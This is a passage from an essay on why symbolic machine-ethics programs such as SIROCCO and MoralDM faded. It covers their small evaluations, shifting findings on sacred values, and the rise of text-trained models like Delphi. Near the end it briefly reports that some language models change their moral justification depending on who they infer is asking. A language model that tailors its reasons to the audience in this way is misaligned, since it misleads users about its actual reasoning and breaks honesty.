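The popularity of different methods doesn't suggest that rules drove researchers away either. Tolmeijer et al. found that logical reasoning, which includes systems of rules, was the most common technique in their survey, while case-based reasoning was one of the least common. If writing rules had been the decisive obstacle, we would expect rule-based programs to be the rarer kind. However, a prototype needs only a few rules, and writing them becomes a burden when someone tries to extend the program. Rules may therefore explain why individual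 programs stayed small, but not why researchers gave up on cases in particular.

### Small tests that nobody shared

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues covered 49 papers, according to a later review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024). Over half of the systems had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About half of the rest had a formal proof that the system follows its specification, and the others were tested against an outside standard. The survey also found few data sets, no benchmarks for checking whether a system worked, and no agreement on what the correct output is.

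Even these counts may be too high. The survey lists CareBot among the systems tested against laws, although Madl and Franklin published no results from any moral test.

The survey listed two LIDA publications separately, and its categories varied from program to program:

| Program | Type of ethical theory | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Particularism | Experts |
| SIROCCO | Deontological | Experts |
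| MoralDM | Mixed, with moral rules dominant | Non-experts |
| LIDA proposal (2010) | Ambiguous | None |
| CareBot, based on LIDA (2015) | Ambiguous | Laws |

Particularism is the view that general principles are too crude to settle individual cases. "Particularist" would describe SIROCCO at least as well as "deontological" does, since McLaren and Ashley thought that the principles in the engineering code get their meaning from cases. But relabelling the program would not make its results comparable with MoralDM's, because SIROCCO retrieves precedents and MoralDM chooses an action.

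Results were hard to compare even within one laboratory. The 2008 and 2015 tests of MoralDM used partly different dilemmas, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much the 2015 method improved on the 2008 one.

The tests were also too small to measure progress. A program that gets 69 percent of dilemmas right on average would score 8 out of 8 about once in 20 tests. Researchers would need roughly 200 dilemmas per program to reliably distinguish between programs that are right 80 and 90 percent of the time, if they tested them on separate sets. A group could have considerably improved MoralDM by doubling its library and had no convincing way to show the improvement.

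Tolmeijer et al. suggest that machine ethics was a "polycentric oligarchy", the sociologist Richard Whitley's term for a field in which several separate groups of scholars confirm one another's assumptions and rarely talk to groups with different views. The field was also small, so a researcher could spend months encoding cases for a test that would interest perhaps two other groups.

The engineering board's collection is the best counterexample. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended that experts in each domain assemble typical cases with agreed answers, and the board had been publishing something close to this since the 1950s. Anyone could have used the citations in its opinions as a shared test. Rauch's 2026 work compared several retrieval methods on such citations. A suitable collection was clearly not enough when nobody had agreed to compete on it.

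The lack of good tests seems to have influenced Blass's choice of subject, if no one else's. Blass describes legal precedents as a rich setting for experiments because a researcher can have a program infer a rule from a series of decisions, then compare it with the rule that judges apply in the next real case. With moral dilemmas, there is rarely a next case that a recognised authority has decided.

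### What psychologists found in the meantime

The psychology behind the programs may also have gone out of date. MoralDM is built on the assumption that people with sacred values pay less attention to quantities. But in Bartels and Medin's 2007 experiment, students with more sacred values were more sensitive to quantity when they answered a series of yes-or-no questions.

Bartels and Medin compare this to selling an heirloom. People may be reluctant to sell it at any price, but once they decide to, respect for the heirloom may lead them to insist on the best possible price. Bartels (2008) followed up in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* by testing how task constraints can shift people's focus between moral rules and consequences.

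The 2007 result was weakest for the convoy dilemma, MoralDM's main example. The difference between people with and without sacred values was not statistically reliable for this dilemma in either format. Bartels and Medin attribute this, at least in the first format, to the large number of students who held human life sacred, which left few others to compare them with.

Their measure of sensitivity in the yes-or-no format also has a problem. A student's score was the highest level of harm at which they would still act. Someone who agreed to act at every level therefore received the top score of 0.9, although the numbers had never changed their answer. Bartels and Medin mention in a footnote that, according to Baron, a score of 0 may reflect a simple preference for not acting, and a score of 0.9 a simple preference for acting. If many students answered that way, the experiment shows that the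 format made people with sacred values more willing to act, but not that they paid more attention to quantity.

MoralDM's designers knew about this research. Medin also worked at Northwestern, and Dehghani and colleagues cited the experiment in 2008 for the point that sensitivity to outcomes depends on attention. They could have represented this effect by lowering k, their parameter for insensitivity to quantity, whenever a question presupposes a trade-off, but their published procedure doesn't do this. The change would have been small compared with writing the rules for Iran, but it would have added another special rule.

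The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell later proposed a more fundamental alternative called deontological coherence. They drew on research into how people reason about regulations and how people reach coherent decisions, two areas in which legal philosophy had guided psychological theory. They wanted a single framework to replace the separate heuristics and biases that psychologists had used to explain moral judgments.

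In a coherence account, people's beliefs about the facts, their moral principles and their inclination towards a choice influence one another until they fit together reasonably well. For example, someone inclined to leave the food convoy on its original route may start to doubt that the second camp has 1,000 people in danger, or come to feel that the first camp has a stronger claim because it was expecting the food. These new beliefs then make the choice seem more obviously right.

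MoralDM's rules go from the stated facts to a choice, and the choice never changes the program's information about the camps. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by asking people, before and after they decide, how reliable the numbers are. If coherence matters, people who refuse to divert the convoy should trust the numbers less afterwards, a change MoralDM cannot produce.

This is a good reason to replace MoralDM's rules, but not to stop modelling moral judgment with explicit programs. A programmer can represent beliefs, principles and choices as linked items that raise or lower one another's strength, and recalculate those strengths until they settle. Such a program would be easy to inspect. The new theory might have encouraged more modelling, as it did when Bretz and Sun set out to challenge Greene's account.

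Changes in the psychology of sacred values also matter little for Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, because neither program depends on students' answers to questions about such values.

### People, money and models trained on text

MoralDM usually depended on one doctoral student at a time, and a program without outside users can end when one person changes career. Dehghani developed it until completing a dissertation in 2009, and Blass extended it from about 2015. Blass then entered a joint programme in law and computer science, and in a 2023 dissertation thanked Forbus for supporting an unusual path that changed direction more than twice.

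A shortage of money is a less convincing explanation for MoralDM. The 2008 paper acknowledges a grant from a United States Air Force research initiative. The Office of Naval Research funded the 2015 experiment, and the Air Force funded Blass's dissertation on court cases. The sponsors continued to support research on analogy at Northwestern, so the group probably could have spent some of that money on moral dilemmas. For the other programs, the published record contains too little about funding to judge.

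Models trained on text changed the task most. The clearest early example is Delphi, a neural language model that Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021 and trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. A user could type an action in ordinary English and receive a verdict within seconds. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save one's child as okay, without anyone having to encode the situation or write rules for it by hand.

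Delphi's collection was more than 25,000 times the size of SIROCCO's 1999 library. The comparison is a little unfair because an engineering opinion in SIROCCO's library contains far more information than a short phrase with a verdict in Delphi's collection. But it shows how much more material a program could use once people no longer had to translate each case into a formal language.

The 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* describes Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States. MoralDM had a similar aim, to match the majority in an experiment. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi generalised better than off-the-shelf language models but had limited awareness of other cultures and was susceptible to bias. They also experimented with combining its learned judgments with explicit moral principles, which suggests that such principles still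 had some use even when a system could learn from examples.

Delphi appeared too late to have caused the original decline. It came 18 years after the last known version of SIROCCO, six years after the last test of MoralDM, and three years after the CLARION model. Other learning systems had not displaced the older methods by then. Tolmeijer et al. found that only about 10 percent of the papers in their 2020 survey took a pure learning approach, and that most relied on classical techniques such as logic.

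Text-trained models are a much better explanation for what happened afterwards. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which people rated language models' moral advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists. A researcher who mainly wants sensible answers to new dilemmas now has little reason to spend a year building a case library.

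The same summary describes weaknesses that would have been easier to find and correct in a symbolic program. Some models endorse an abstract principle and then give judgments on particular cases that conflict with it. Some change their justification depending on who they infer is asking. MoralDM had serious faults, but it gave the same reasons for not redirecting the convoy no matter who ran it.

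Researchers have also used prompts to give language models some of the structure of the older programs. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports a test of 12 open-source models on four collections of moral problems. Prompts that guided the models through values, ethical theories or reasoning steps produced more coherent and context-sensitive answers than prompts that asked only for a label. With further training, smaller models could learn to imitate the larger models' reasoning. With such prompts, a designer can still choose the ethical theory, as the makers of the symbolic programs did, but no longer has to spell out how it applies to each case.

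Such prompting is convenient, but the steps a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. To test whether people decide by analogy, a psychologist still needs to control the model's memories and matching process. MoralDM offered that control, and a version with hundreds of cases would take far less work to build today than in 2008 because a language model could encode the stories.
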